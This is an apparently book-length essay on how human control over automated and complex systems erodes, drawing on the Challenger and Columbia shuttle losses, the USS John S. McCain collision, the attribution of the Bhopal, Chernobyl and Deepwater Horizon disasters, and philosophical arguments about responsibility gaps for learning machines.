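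Rasmussen likewise thought the most promising remedy was to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. He had less confidence in just widening the safety margin, because people tend to adapt and use it up. He thought safety campaigns could help, but only while managers kept them going, since the pressure to save money and effort never stops.

After Challenger, NASA began to record every anomaly and track the trends, but measurement alone did not prevent a second disaster. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had been coming loose for years. A few days after the accident, the shuttle programme manager held up a piece of foam and discounted it as the cause, saying "We were comfortable with it."

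Better records are of limited use if the people who keep them cannot stop a launch. The commission had asked for a safety office with its own money and direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA set up the office without that authority, and the safety staff at each space centre still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

The investigators of the Columbia accident found largely the same organisational causes as those behind the Challenger accident. This finding is less independent support for Vaughan's theory than it seems, because she worked on the investigators' staff and they used her research on Challenger for the comparison.

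### Two firms that remove their checks

Automation often reduces costs and effort, so managers and staff may both welcome it. Competition can add pressure to automate. Suppose two insurance firms use software to decide claims and employ people to check the decisions. Each firm can keep or remove these checks. In the table, the first number in each pair is firm A's yearly profit and the second is firm B's.

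| | B keeps its checks | B removes its checks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its checks | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A removes its checks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its checks, A earns 4 by removing its own and 3 by keeping them. If B removes its checks, A earns 2 by removing its own and 1 by keeping them. A therefore earns more by removing its checks whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both remove them and earn 2 each, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm decided that the industry should do without human checks, and both might have voted against it.

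The result depends on the numbers in the table, which may differ for real firms. If the software makes fewer mistakes than the people who check it, both firms might earn 4 without the checks. They would still remove the checks, but both would be better off. Automatic safety devices such as railway interlockings are probably closer to this case. The table also leaves out customers. If both firms cut their prices as well as their checks, customers may gain more than the firms lose, provided mistakes are rare.

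Customers may also punish a firm for its failures. In the table, removing the checks is worth exactly 1 to a firm whatever its rival does, so a firm will keep them if removing them costs it more than 1 a year on average. Suppose each failure costs the firm 20 in lost business. If removing the checks causes a failure every ten years, the average cost is 2 a year and the firm should keep them. If it causes a failure every 50 years, the average cost is only 0.4 a year and removal still pays. A fine or a court award would have the same effect. But managers must estimate the cost before a failure happens, and after several quiet years they may underestimate it, as the manager of the chemical works did.

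Firms that compete for many years could also avoid this outcome if each kept its checks for as long as its rival did. A firm that dropped its checks first would gain 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3) and lose 1 in every later year (2 instead of 3), so it would be worse off overall from the third year on. This works only if each firm can tell whether the other is still checking claims, which outsiders can't easily see at an insurance firm. A regulator with the power to inspect both firms could require the checks instead.

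The example shows that competition can cause a loss of human control that no competitor wants, but not that it usually does. Whether AI laboratories are in this position depends on the same details. Competition is also not the only cause. At the software company that told its engineers to double their output, management chose the target, and human review fell as a result.

### What makes a step hard to undo

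Once both insurance firms have removed their checks, neither can restore them alone without its profit falling from 2 to 1. Other obstacles grow with time, even for an organisation with no competitors. Operators lose skills they no longer use, and eventually nobody is left who can teach them. The organisation scraps the old equipment, and suppliers stop making parts for it. Other systems come to depend on the new one. If a railway's signalling software supplies the times on passenger displays and the data for planning crews' shifts, returning to manual signalling means replacing those connections too. People may even adjust their goals to suit the machinery, which Langdon Winner called reverse adaptation.

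As a result, an organisation can get stuck with a system it would no longer choose. Suppose a company would save 2 a year by going back to its old method, and it plans five years ahead. It should be willing to pay up to 10 to switch back. Soon after the automation, switching back might cost only 3, mostly for refresher training. Ten years later it might cost 15, because the company would have to buy equipment, recruit teachers and rewrite other software. The company would then keep the automation, even though the old method would still be cheaper to run.

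The American historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power networks, described a broader version of this as technological momentum. People can shape a young system fairly easily. As it grows, it acquires expensive equipment, specialists whose careers depend on it and organisations with an interest in keeping it going. It then begins to shape society more than society shapes it. Hughes still thought change was possible, and pointed out that American carmakers had turned to smaller and cleaner cars after 1970 under pressure from many directions at once.

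### The US Navy brings back its throttles

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore, and ten of the destroyer's sailors died. A year earlier, technicians had replaced the ship's traditional steering controls with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, which sailors operated largely through touchscreens. ProPublica journalists Miller, Rose and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Navy had wanted to save money by using fewer sailors. A dozen or more people could crowd a destroyer's bridge, and the new system would let as few as three navigate the ship.

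Nobody seems to have made a single decision to remove physical throttles, the levers that control a ship's speed. In USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019), Rear Admiral Bill Galinis explained that the Navy had no particular specification for bridge design, which gave a lot of say to shipbuilders, who wanted to use new technology. As a result, the Navy "got away from the physical throttles".

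The crew also got used to the new system's faults. It raised 63 alerts on the McCain in August 2017 alone, mostly about the steering, and the crew fixed most of them quickly, often by restarting the system. On other ships, sailors deleted vessels from its tracking list before the total reached 150, because a larger number could make it malfunction. Yet an official told Miller and colleagues that the Navy's database of problems with major ship systems had no report mentioning the navigation system until 2018. The alerts would have been easy to count, but they weren't in the database, where senior officers might have noticed a trend.

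By the night of the accident, the captain no longer trusted the automatic functions in crowded waters and had ordered a backup manual mode. At about 5:20 a.m. he told one sailor to keep steering while another took over speed control. During the change, someone accidentally transferred the steering to the second sailor's station as well. When the first sailor turned the wheel and nothing happened, he reported that the steering had failed. The second sailor then slowed the ship but didn't realise that the controls for its two propellers were no longer linked. Only the left-hand propeller slowed, which made the ship turn left faster, into the tanker's path. The ships collided three minutes and 19 seconds after the first sailor's report.

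The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the steering had worked throughout. According to its findings, as PassageMaker reproduces them, the touchscreen design had made the crew's errors more likely, and the crew would probably have avoided the collision by pressing an override button when the steering seemed to fail. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) identifies the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which had led to inadequate training and procedures.

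These findings do not support a general reduction in automation. In the computer-assisted mode, both sailors would have had to confirm a transfer of steering, but the backup mode the captain preferred had no such safeguard. The NTSB therefore recommended computer-assisted steering at all times except in emergencies. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes the NTSB's more specific criticism of the touchscreens, which pointed out that operators can see and feel the position of a mechanical throttle. A sailor with two levers would have been more likely to notice that he had moved only one.

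The Navy then surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. Galinis said the throttles had probably been their most common request, and he put the touchscreens in the category of "just because you can doesn't mean you should". In 2019 the Navy planned to install the first new throttle the following summer and to refit 32 existing destroyers over seven years. It kept touchscreens for other functions but simplified them. Progress was slow. Sullivan (2023) reported in *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* that sailors from the destroyer USS Fitzgerald were training ashore in May 2023 because their ship would not have the new system until the next year.

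Several things made this withdrawal possible. Ten deaths and a public investigation had drawn attention to the controls, and the Navy asked the people who used them what they wanted. Most of its ships still had mechanical throttles, so the equipment and the skills had not disappeared. Engineers could supply the new throttle almost as a kit that would be fairly easy to install during routine maintenance. The Navy also owned all the ships and had no competitor that could undercut it in the meantime.

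The Navy put back only one control and kept the computer system behind it, on which it planned to spend almost half a billion dollars across more than 60 destroyers. After the collision, it also ordered captains to have one sailor steer and another control the speed whenever they used the system, which reduced the savings in crew.

Private companies sometimes withdraw automation too. In April 2018 Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, admitted that the company had automated too much of its Model 3 production. Tesla was missing its production targets, and Musk said it had removed a complex network of conveyor belts that did not work. Tesla had many of the same advantages as the Navy, since the system was new, other car factories still relied on people for much of their assembly work, and Tesla could change its own factory without asking anyone.

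Competition gave Tesla a reason to reverse its automation, because automation that slows production loses money. The two insurance firms are in a harder position, since each profits from its own automation even though they are both worse off when both automate. The Navy and Tesla cases show that people can undo automation that visibly fails its owner, but neither organization had to give up a system that still gave it an advantage over a rival.

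## How industrial disasters are attributed

The National Transportation Safety Board named the US Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause of the John S. McCain collision. It could instead have named the sailor who slowed only one propeller, or the designers of the touchscreen that made this mistake easy. All of them contributed, so the board had to choose which to put first. Attribution means assigning the causes of an event, and sometimes the blame, to people, organisations, designs or conditions. A famous disaster may prove much less than people think when they cite it, as they often do, to show that machines have escaped human control or that nobody controls a large organisation. How much it proves depends on how investigators reached their conclusions.

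### Where an inquiry stops

An investigator usually starts from the damage and works backwards. Suppose a tank overflowed because an operator left a valve open. She left it open because a gauge was wrong. Nobody had repaired the gauge because the company had cut its maintenance staff, which it did because the price of its product had fallen. Each of these explanations is true, and the investigator could trace the causes further back.

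Rasmussen, who described how work drifts towards the boundary of safety, also argued that investigators tend to stop when they reach a familiar cause that they know how to correct. An operator's mistake is a convenient place to stop because the employer can retrain or dismiss the operator, whereas nobody at the plant can change the price of the product. Stopping there is reasonable if the aim is to prevent another overflow, but it means that the cause identified depends partly on who is investigating. A plant manager may stop at the gauge, while a regulator with power over staffing has a reason to examine staffing as well.

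Two inquiries may also name different causes because their mandates differ, even when they agree on every event. A court has to decide who owes what to whom, so it looks for a breach of duty by the parties before it. An accident bureau such as the French BEA investigates to prevent further accidents and does not assign legal blame.

Companies that face claims for compensation often pay for their own investigations. They have the best access to the site and staff, but also a strong interest in the result. Their findings may still be correct, but outsiders should ask whether anyone without that interest could examine the same evidence.

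Even a neutral investigator of an accident knows how it ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups different endings and told others none, then asked how likely each ending had been, based only on the description. People who had heard an ending rated it as more likely than people who had heard none, and it also affected which facts in the description they considered relevant. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

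In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight bias affects judgements of negligence. They asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding at a bridge, and 24 per cent said it should. Others received the same evidence about the risk but also learned that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and 57 per cent of them judged the city negligent. Investigators can partly guard against this bias by relying on what people knew and wrote down before the accident, such as the flight records of damage to the space shuttle's seals.

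### What the human-error figure counts

People often claim that human error causes 60 to 80 per cent of accidents. This figure is also a common argument for automation, since replacing operators with machines would seem to prevent most accidents.

The figure for the share of accidents caused by human error has no single source. An early version comes from H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and reported in 1931 that unsafe acts caused 88 per cent of industrial accidents. He attributed another 10 per cent to unsafe conditions and thought the remaining 2 per cent unavoidable. He drew on about 75,000 cases from insurers' files and employers' records, and gave each accident one main cause. In 1984 Charles Perrow wrote that investigators typically blamed 60 to 80 per cent of accidents on operators, but he thought this figure misleading, in keeping with his theory of system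 accidents. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, who study aviation accidents, gave a range of 70 to 80 per cent, but they counted every accident to which human error had contributed.

These figures measure different things. Suppose that in 100 accidents, an operator's mistake alone was responsible for 30, a design fault alone for 20, and both together for 50. An investigator who records one cause for each accident, and chooses the operator's mistake whenever there is one, will report that 80 per cent were due to human error. A second investigator who reads the same files just as accurately, but chooses the design fault whenever there is one, will report 70 per cent design faults and 30 per cent human error.

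Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, collected published estimates of the share of accidents attributed to human error and found that they rose from around 20 per cent in the 1960s to 80 per cent or more in the 1990s. Over that period equipment became more reliable, which leaves a larger share for people even if they make no more mistakes than before, and investigators paid more attention to human behaviour. These are more likely explanations than a fourfold increase in carelessness among operators. The share also depends on whose mistakes count as human error, and it approaches 100 per cent if those of designers and managers are included.

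A more basic problem with using the figure to argue for automation is that it omits the accidents people prevent. Suppose a plant develops 1,000 dangerous faults a year. Its operators correct 980 of them, mishandle 20, and cause 5 further accidents. An investigator could fairly attribute all 25 accidents to human error. But if the company removed the operators and changed nothing else, it would have 1,000 accidents a year. To decide whether to automate, the company needs to know how often a machine would handle the same faults correctly, and it can't learn this from accident files alone.

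### Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of highly poisonous methyl isocyanate over the surrounding neighbourhoods. Estimates of the death toll range from 2,500 to 10,000, and many survivors never recovered their health. The factory belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, in which the American company Union Carbide held just over half the shares.

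Investigators on all sides accept that a large amount of water got into tank E610, which held about 40 tonnes of MIC. The water and MIC reacted and produced heat, which sped up the reaction. The pressure rose until a relief valve opened and let the gas out. The investigators disagree about how the water got in.

According to one account, workers flushing out blocked filter pipes with a hose that evening had not sealed them off from the rest of the pipework, and the water ran through connecting pipes into the tank. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, has summarized the objections to this account. The water pressure seems to have been too low, closed valves stood in the way, and when investigators drilled into the lowest point of one of the connecting pipes two months later, they found no water. These objections are not decisive, because nobody knows exactly which valves the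 workers opened and closed. Hot gas from the tank could also have blown the pipe dry, or the water could have escaped through leaking joints.

Union Carbide argued instead that someone had put the water in on purpose. It had already suggested sabotage to an Indian commission of inquiry when the Los Angeles Times published *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*. Ashok Kalelkar gave the fullest version of the theory in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents* (1988), a paper for a conference of chemical engineers. He worked for Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm that Union Carbide had commissioned to report on the disaster. He argued that a disgruntled worker, meaning only to spoil a batch of chemicals, had removed a pressure gauge from the tank and attached a water hose in its place.

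Kalelkar's evidence included the gauge's absence the next morning, staff statements about a hose near the tank, and plant log entries that he believed people had altered to hide what had happened. A direct connection to the tank would also explain how so much water got in without passing through the closed valves. The theory is therefore physically plausible, and in this respect simpler than its rival.

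But its origin is a good reason for caution. CrimeTalk, a website highly critical of Union Carbide, points out that the company presented Kalelkar as an independent consultant although he had belonged to its investigating team. Witnesses interviewed long after a disaster may misremember, and employees who feared prosecution had reasons to lie whichever theory was true. No court has convicted anyone of the alleged sabotage.

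Managers had shut down the refrigeration that was supposed to keep the factory's methyl isocyanate (MIC) cold and slow any reaction. A scrubber, which neutralises escaping gas with caustic soda, was on standby. A flare tower could have burned off some of the gas, but workers had disconnected it to repair a corroded pipe. The water sprays did not reach high enough to catch the gas. The company had also cut the MIC unit's crew from 12 to 6 to save money, and for weeks staff had failed to pressurise the tank properly with nitrogen, which was meant to keep contaminants out.

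India's government argued that Union Carbide had taken design shortcuts and left out safety features that it had installed at its other main MIC plant, in Institute, West Virginia. The government of Madhya Pradesh, the state whose capital is Bhopal, also objected to the quantity of MIC in storage, in a statement reported by the Los Angeles Times. This seems the strongest criticism. Even in perfect working order, the scrubber and the flare might not have coped with a release of 40 tonnes, which could not have happened if the factory had stored only one.

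The sabotage theory is about how the water got in, so it conflicts less than it seems to with these criticisms of the plant's defences, which are about why water in one tank killed thousands of people. A hazardous plant should be able to withstand a misplaced hose, whether the person who placed it was malicious or confused. Whether there was sabotage matters much more for compensation, because a company may owe less for a crime against its plant than for its own neglect.

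India had sued Union Carbide for $3.3 billion. The two sides settled in February 1989 for $470 million, with the approval of India's Supreme Court, so no civil trial decided between the theories. In June 2010 a court in Bhopal convicted seven former managers of the Indian company of causing death by negligence and sentenced them to two years in prison. They appealed and remained free on bail. Warren Anderson, who had headed the American company, died in 2014 without standing trial. The Indian government later asked the Supreme Court to increase the settlement through a "curative petition", the last remedy available in Indian law. The court refused in March 2023, so the 1989 settlement stands.

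The convictions give some support to the account of neglected safeguards, but the court could punish only the defendants who had appeared before it. Its verdict therefore shows little about how much of the fault lay with the American parent company. A writer in JPT, a journal for petroleum engineers, says that interference from vested interests made Bhopal difficult to investigate, and doubts that the whole truth will ever be known.

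### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), first gave its account of the causes in *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1986), known as INSAG-1. It revised this account in *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), known as INSAG-7.

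The operators at Chernobyl were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. Electrical specialists had planned the test, assuming it would not affect nuclear safety. The reactor was supposed to be producing 700 to 1,000 megawatts (MW) of heat, but its output fell to 30 MW during the preparations. The operators could only raise it to 200 MW, even after withdrawing most of the control rods, which slow the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons, but they still went ahead with the test.

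The reactor's design made this very dangerous. The cooling water also absorbed neutrons, and steam absorbs far fewer, so if more of the water boiled, the chain reaction could speed up and boil still more of it. Other effects outweighed this one at high power, but not at low power with most of the control rods out.

The other feature was a length of graphite that hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water underneath. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, and since graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction in the lower part of the core sped up. At the rods' top speed of 0.4 metres a second, pushing out the water would take about three seconds (1.25/0.4).

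At 1:23:40 the shift foreman ordered an emergency shutdown. The control rods needed 18 seconds to go all the way in, but according to the Soviet calculations, the reactor reached 100 times its full power within four seconds.

In 1986 the group attributed the accident mainly to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", made worse by specific features of the reactor. It mentioned the effect of steam. But the group had one week to write its report, and nearly all its information came from the Soviet delegation, which did not describe the defect in the rods. The Soviet government's own analysis emphasised human error more than the reactor's design, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986), which obtained a summary. Time's *Soviet Union Anatomy of a Catastrophe* quotes Andronik Petrosyants, a senior Soviet nuclear official, blaming "gross violations of operating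 regulations by the workers".

Western experts had their own reason to accept the Soviet emphasis on human error, because they needed to reassure the public that the same accident could not happen at home. Nuclear Engineering International describes how they endorsed this explanation while stressing how much Western reactors differed from Soviet ones.

By 1992 the group had new analyses, including reports by two Soviet commissions. It went back over the individual charges against the operators.

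| What happened | INSAG's view in 1986 | INSAG's view in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor ran below 700 MW | The rules forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Power fell to 30 MW | An operator made an error | The cause is unknown, and the control system may have been at fault |
| Staff switched off the emergency cooling | This violated a safety principle but did not affect the explosion | The chief engineer had the authority to allow it and did, but leaving it off for 11 hours showed a poor attitude to safety |
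| Staff blocked the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | The shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might itself have set off the explosion |
| Too few rods remained in the core | Staff ignored a clear warning on a printout | Staff broke a rule but probably did not know the current figure, or why it mattered so much |

The operators lacked information partly because of how the plant was designed. The computer that calculated how much control the rods still provided stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. The automatic protection system did not use that result.

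The most important new fact was that engineers had known about the problem with the rods. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had revealed it in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants and said he would correct it, but he changed nothing before the Chernobyl accident. A reactor of the same type near Leningrad had also had an accident in 1975, and the staff at Chernobyl never learned what had caused it. Hindsight bias cannot explain away these warnings, because engineers had them before the explosion.

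The group therefore shifted much of its emphasis from the operators to the design of the reactor and to a lack of "safety culture", its term for the attitudes and practices that put safety first. In 1986 it had used the term mainly to criticise the plant, but now it applied the term to the designers, builders and regulators of the whole Soviet nuclear industry. It still thought that many of the operators' actions were badly misjudged, and it condemned their decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was in the wrong state. It left open what had started the surge, because several weaknesses in the reactor could have done so.

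Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's former deputy chief engineer, thought that even the revised account was unfair. His article *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (Dyatlov, 1995) disputed the claim that the high flow of water had caused boiling at the bottom of the core and made the reactor unstable. He said he had already told the IAEA this in 1987. Dyatlov had supervised the test and gone to prison for it, so he had an obvious interest in blaming the reactor. But the operators' critics had interests too, and several of the charges against his staff turned out to be based on rules that did not exist.

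After the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, Soviet engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same type. They made the emergency shutdown faster, reduced the effect of steam on reactor power, and displayed in the control room a figure that operators had lacked. These reactors then ran for decades without another such explosion, which is further evidence that the design was largely to blame. But operators also had stricter rules and had learned from the accident, so it is unclear from their record how much each change contributed.

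### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave an oil well called Macondo, about 5,000 feet below the surface of the Gulf of Mexico. The oil company BP was in charge of the well. Transocean supplied the rig and its crew, and Halliburton provided the cement and helped monitor the well. On the evening of 20 April, oil and gas rose through the well and exploded, killing 11 people. The rig sank two days later, and oil poured into the sea for 87 days.

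Before leaving, the crew had to check that the cement at the bottom of the well was keeping the oil and gas out. In a "negative pressure test", they reduced the pressure inside the well and watched whether it built up again. Pressure built up again in the drill pipe, a sign of a leak. But a second pipe, the kill line, showed no pressure, and BP and Transocean staff concluded that the well had passed. They then began to remove the heavy drilling fluid that had been holding the oil and gas down.

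President Obama set up a national commission to find the causes of the Deepwater Horizon disaster and recommend reforms. Its co-chairs presented its conclusions to Congress in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly* (Graham and Reilly, 2011). They traced most of the mistakes to "a failure of management" by all three companies, such as poor training, poor communication and a series of late changes to the well that nobody properly assessed. Many of the decisions that increased the risk also saved time and money. The government regulator was also weak. It collected revenue from offshore drilling while policing its safety, and it had no rule on how to carry out the pressure test. The commission's final report, quoted in Scientific American's *Safety First*, called the root causes "systemic" and warned that such a disaster might well happen again.

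The commission looked well beyond the rig crew, to managers and regulators. A commentary from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, argued that the commission should also have examined how BP's leadership had failed, so that other companies' directors would see what they had to change.

The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, which heard the claims for damages, assigned 67 per cent of the fault to BP, 30 per cent to Transocean and 3 per cent to Halliburton in its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014). Judge Carl Barbier found BP reckless and the other two negligent.

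The judge identified six failures by Transocean, including the crew's misreading of the pressure test and their delay in closing the well. But he held that BP had contributed to most of them. BP had pumped leftover material into the well to save money, and this caused the false reading in the kill line. BP had also told the crew to switch the test to the kill line instead of the drill pipe, which they normally used. A BP engineer on shore had pointed out the abnormal pressures to BP's supervisor on the rig, but the Transocean crew did not know this. The judge also considered that Transocean's crew had to respond to a rapidly worsening emergency, whereas BP had made its choices over a much longer period.

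The commission and the court disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. The judge divided all of the fault among the defendants, and the regulator was not one of them. The commission and the judge also disagreed about whether the flawed design of the cement helped cause the blowout. The commission's investigators listed it among the key errors. The judge agreed that the cement was unstable and called Halliburton's conduct over it egregious, but found that the instability had not caused the blowout, because the cement had gone to the wrong place through a break near the bottom of the well. He therefore assigned Halliburton no fault for the cement, and its 3 per cent share of the fault was for poor monitoring.

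These percentages are shares of liability, not measurements of how much each company physically contributed to the disaster. If either reading the test correctly or closing the well promptly would have prevented the disaster, then each failure was necessary for all of the damage, and an engineer could not sensibly attribute 60 per cent of the oil to one and 40 per cent to the other. A court still has to divide the liability. The judge acknowledged that he could not do this by counting mistakes and had to weigh their seriousness and their role in the accident.

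The Deepwater Horizon's last defence was its blowout preventer, a partly automatic stack of valves on the seabed. It had two blades, called blind shear rams, that could cut through the drill pipe and seal the well. They should have closed by themselves after the explosions. Judge Barbier found that poor maintenance had prevented this, and that the rams would have sealed the well if the automatic function had worked.

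According to *New report on BP oil spill points to faulty blowout preventer procedures* (Mufson, 2014), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) instead concluded that the rams probably did activate that night. It thought the pipe had already buckled and moved off-centre, so the blades punctured it and released even more oil. Earlier investigators knew the pipe was bent but assumed it had buckled days later, whereas the CSB concluded that it buckled in the first minutes of the blowout. The board also found wiring faults in both of the preventer's control units and a drained battery in one, although the automatic function of the other passed later tests.

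If the judge is right, better maintenance would have stopped the spill. But if the board is right, a perfectly maintained blowout preventer could still fail in the same way, and engineers need a design that can cut a bent pipe.

### What the three disasters show about automation

Each disaster has had more than one official or expert explanation, but the explanations changed for different reasons.

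| Disaster | First attribution | Later attribution | What changed it | Role of automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal | Indian authorities blamed Union Carbide's design and management | Union Carbide's consultant blamed a saboteur; an Indian court convicted local managers of negligence | Competing legal interests more than new evidence that both sides accepted | Small: staff read gauges and operated most equipment by hand |
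| Chernobyl | INSAG mainly blamed operators | INSAG put more weight on the reactor's design and on safety culture | Evidence about the rods and the actual operating rules | Moderate: automatic protection existed, but staff could switch much of it off |
| Deepwater Horizon | The national commission blamed management in three companies and weak regulation | The court divided the fault 67, 30 and 3 per cent | A different legal question and a different finding on the cement | Moderate: the last defence was automatic, but people interpreted the test and controlled the well |

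Chernobyl is the only one of the three disasters for which the later account is clearly better supported than the earlier one. An inquiry does not necessarily get closer to the truth by shifting its focus from operators to management. A management failure is as easy to find after an accident as one of Leveson's unenforced constraints, so investigators should also ask whether correcting it would probably have prevented the accident.

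The Bhopal plant had very little automation, so the disaster there can't show that automation took control away from people. Workers often noticed leaks when their eyes began to sting. Better automatic detection would probably have given them more control, though it would not have guaranteed it. In August 1985, a different toxic chemical leaked from Union Carbide's plant in West Virginia, and more than 130 people needed treatment. That plant had a computer to track leaks, but nobody had programmed it for that chemical.

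Chernobyl comes closer to evidence of too little automation. The IAEA explained in 1986 that the designers had considered operators more reliable than automatic safety circuits. At low power, an operator could have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour, mainly by experience and intuition. Staff could disable some of the automatic protection by connecting a wire. An automatic system that prevented them from withdrawing so many control rods could have helped them, much as interlocking helps railway signallers.

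The emergency shutdown did the opposite of what the operators expected because of a defect in the rods, not in the automation. The graphite would have had the same effect if a person had lowered the rods by hand. The designers did not correct the defect or make sure that operators understood it, which was a failure of communication between people. Still, the operators depended on the shutdown, and this is the best argument that the three disasters offer for the view that automation removes control.

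At Macondo, people misread the pressure test before any automatic device had to act. The blowout preventer's failure shows that automation depends on maintenance and on its designers' assumptions about the pipe. The failure would support the claim that automation removes human control only if the crew had lost a skill or stopped making a check because they relied on the device. That may have happened, but the commission's main findings and the court's division of fault don't depend on it.

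The three disasters better support the claim that one part of a complex organisation can hold information that another part needs and never receives. The designers of the Chernobyl reactor knew about the rods, and BP's engineer on shore had noticed the inconsistent pressures. This claim is weaker than the claim that nobody steers such systems. The Soviet chief designer could have changed the rods. At Macondo, a BP team leader in Houston decided, sometimes almost alone, to go ahead with the cement job after equipment problems, to skip a test of the cement afterwards, and to centre the pipe with 6 devices instead of 21. Union Carbide's managers could have kept the refrigeration running. Each of these people had enough control to make a disaster less likely, though none controlled everything.

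## Who answers when the machine acted

After Chernobyl and Macondo, investigators could name people who had the power to prevent the disaster. Such a person may be harder to find when a machine chose the action. Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" can mean having caused a harm, being to blame for it, or owing compensation for it.

A driver who has a heart attack without warning and hits a parked car has caused the damage. Nobody would blame him, but in some countries he or his insurer must still pay for the repair. If a courier drives carelessly and knocks someone down, the courier is to blame, but the employer usually owes compensation too, even if it chose and trained its drivers well.

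Lawmakers can decide who pays whether or not anyone did wrong. For example, a 2024 European Union directive makes manufacturers liable for defects in software as well as in physical objects, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. But passing a law cannot make someone blameworthy. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some forms of liability require only a causal connection, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Punishing people who lacked these would be unfair, and courts might refuse to do it.

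### Matthias's argument for a gap

A responsibility gap occurs when someone seems to be owed an answer for a harm but no person meets the usual conditions for blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn will produce more and more of these gaps.

His first premise is that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can learn from the manual what to expect, so an operator who follows the manual controls the machine and is responsible for the result. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

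The second premise is that a machine that learns while in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias's example is an office-tower lift that learns from passengers' movements where to wait. It learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes. Suppose it strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The building's staff did not choose those settings, and they cannot follow 16 lifts on 90 floors closely enough to correct each decision.

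Matthias adds that people will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot manage tasks like traffic control or medical diagnosis. Society must then either blame people for things they could not control or find another way to deal with harms that are nobody's fault.

Some harm was nobody's fault even before machines could learn. Matthias accepts that if a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He fears that learning machines will make such cases common.

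The weakest step in the argument is from "nobody could predict this action" to "nobody had enough control". Suppose a company has 10,000 delivery robots, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of injuring someone in a year. The company can't predict which robots will injure someone, but it should expect about ten injuries, and the chance of a year without any is less than one in 20,000 (0.999^10,000). If a cheap sensor would have prevented most of these injuries, the company is to blame for leaving it out.

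Matthias replies that statistics don't guarantee against a particular error, so they don't settle who is responsible for it. But he concedes that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warnings. A company can likewise be to blame for releasing a machine too early, testing it badly or hiding its faults, even if it didn't predict any single action. Many AI programs also stop learning before their release and stay the same until the next update, so the developer can at least test the version it sells. The responsibility gap that remains covers harm that a machine causes even though everyone has taken reasonable care.

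### Many hands, and the sceptics

Responsibility can be hard to assign even when no machine learning is involved. In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied this idea to computing. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, recounts one of Nissenbaum's examples, the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Many programmers and executives had helped develop the machine, which obscured the responsibility of the most important ones.

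This problem differs from Matthias's. Suppose a machine is dangerous only if three things are true, and three departments each know a different one. Nobody in the company knows that the machine is dangerous, although between them the departments have enough information to work it out. A manager responsible for collecting this information could prevent an accident, and would be an obvious person to question if one happened anyway. Appointing that manager would not help with a danger that nobody could have discovered.

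Several philosophers think Matthias's worry is exaggerated. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can extend to new technologies. People can ask what an action shows about someone's character, demand reasons for it, or impose consequences, and a case that rules out one of these responses may still allow another. Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm it causes.

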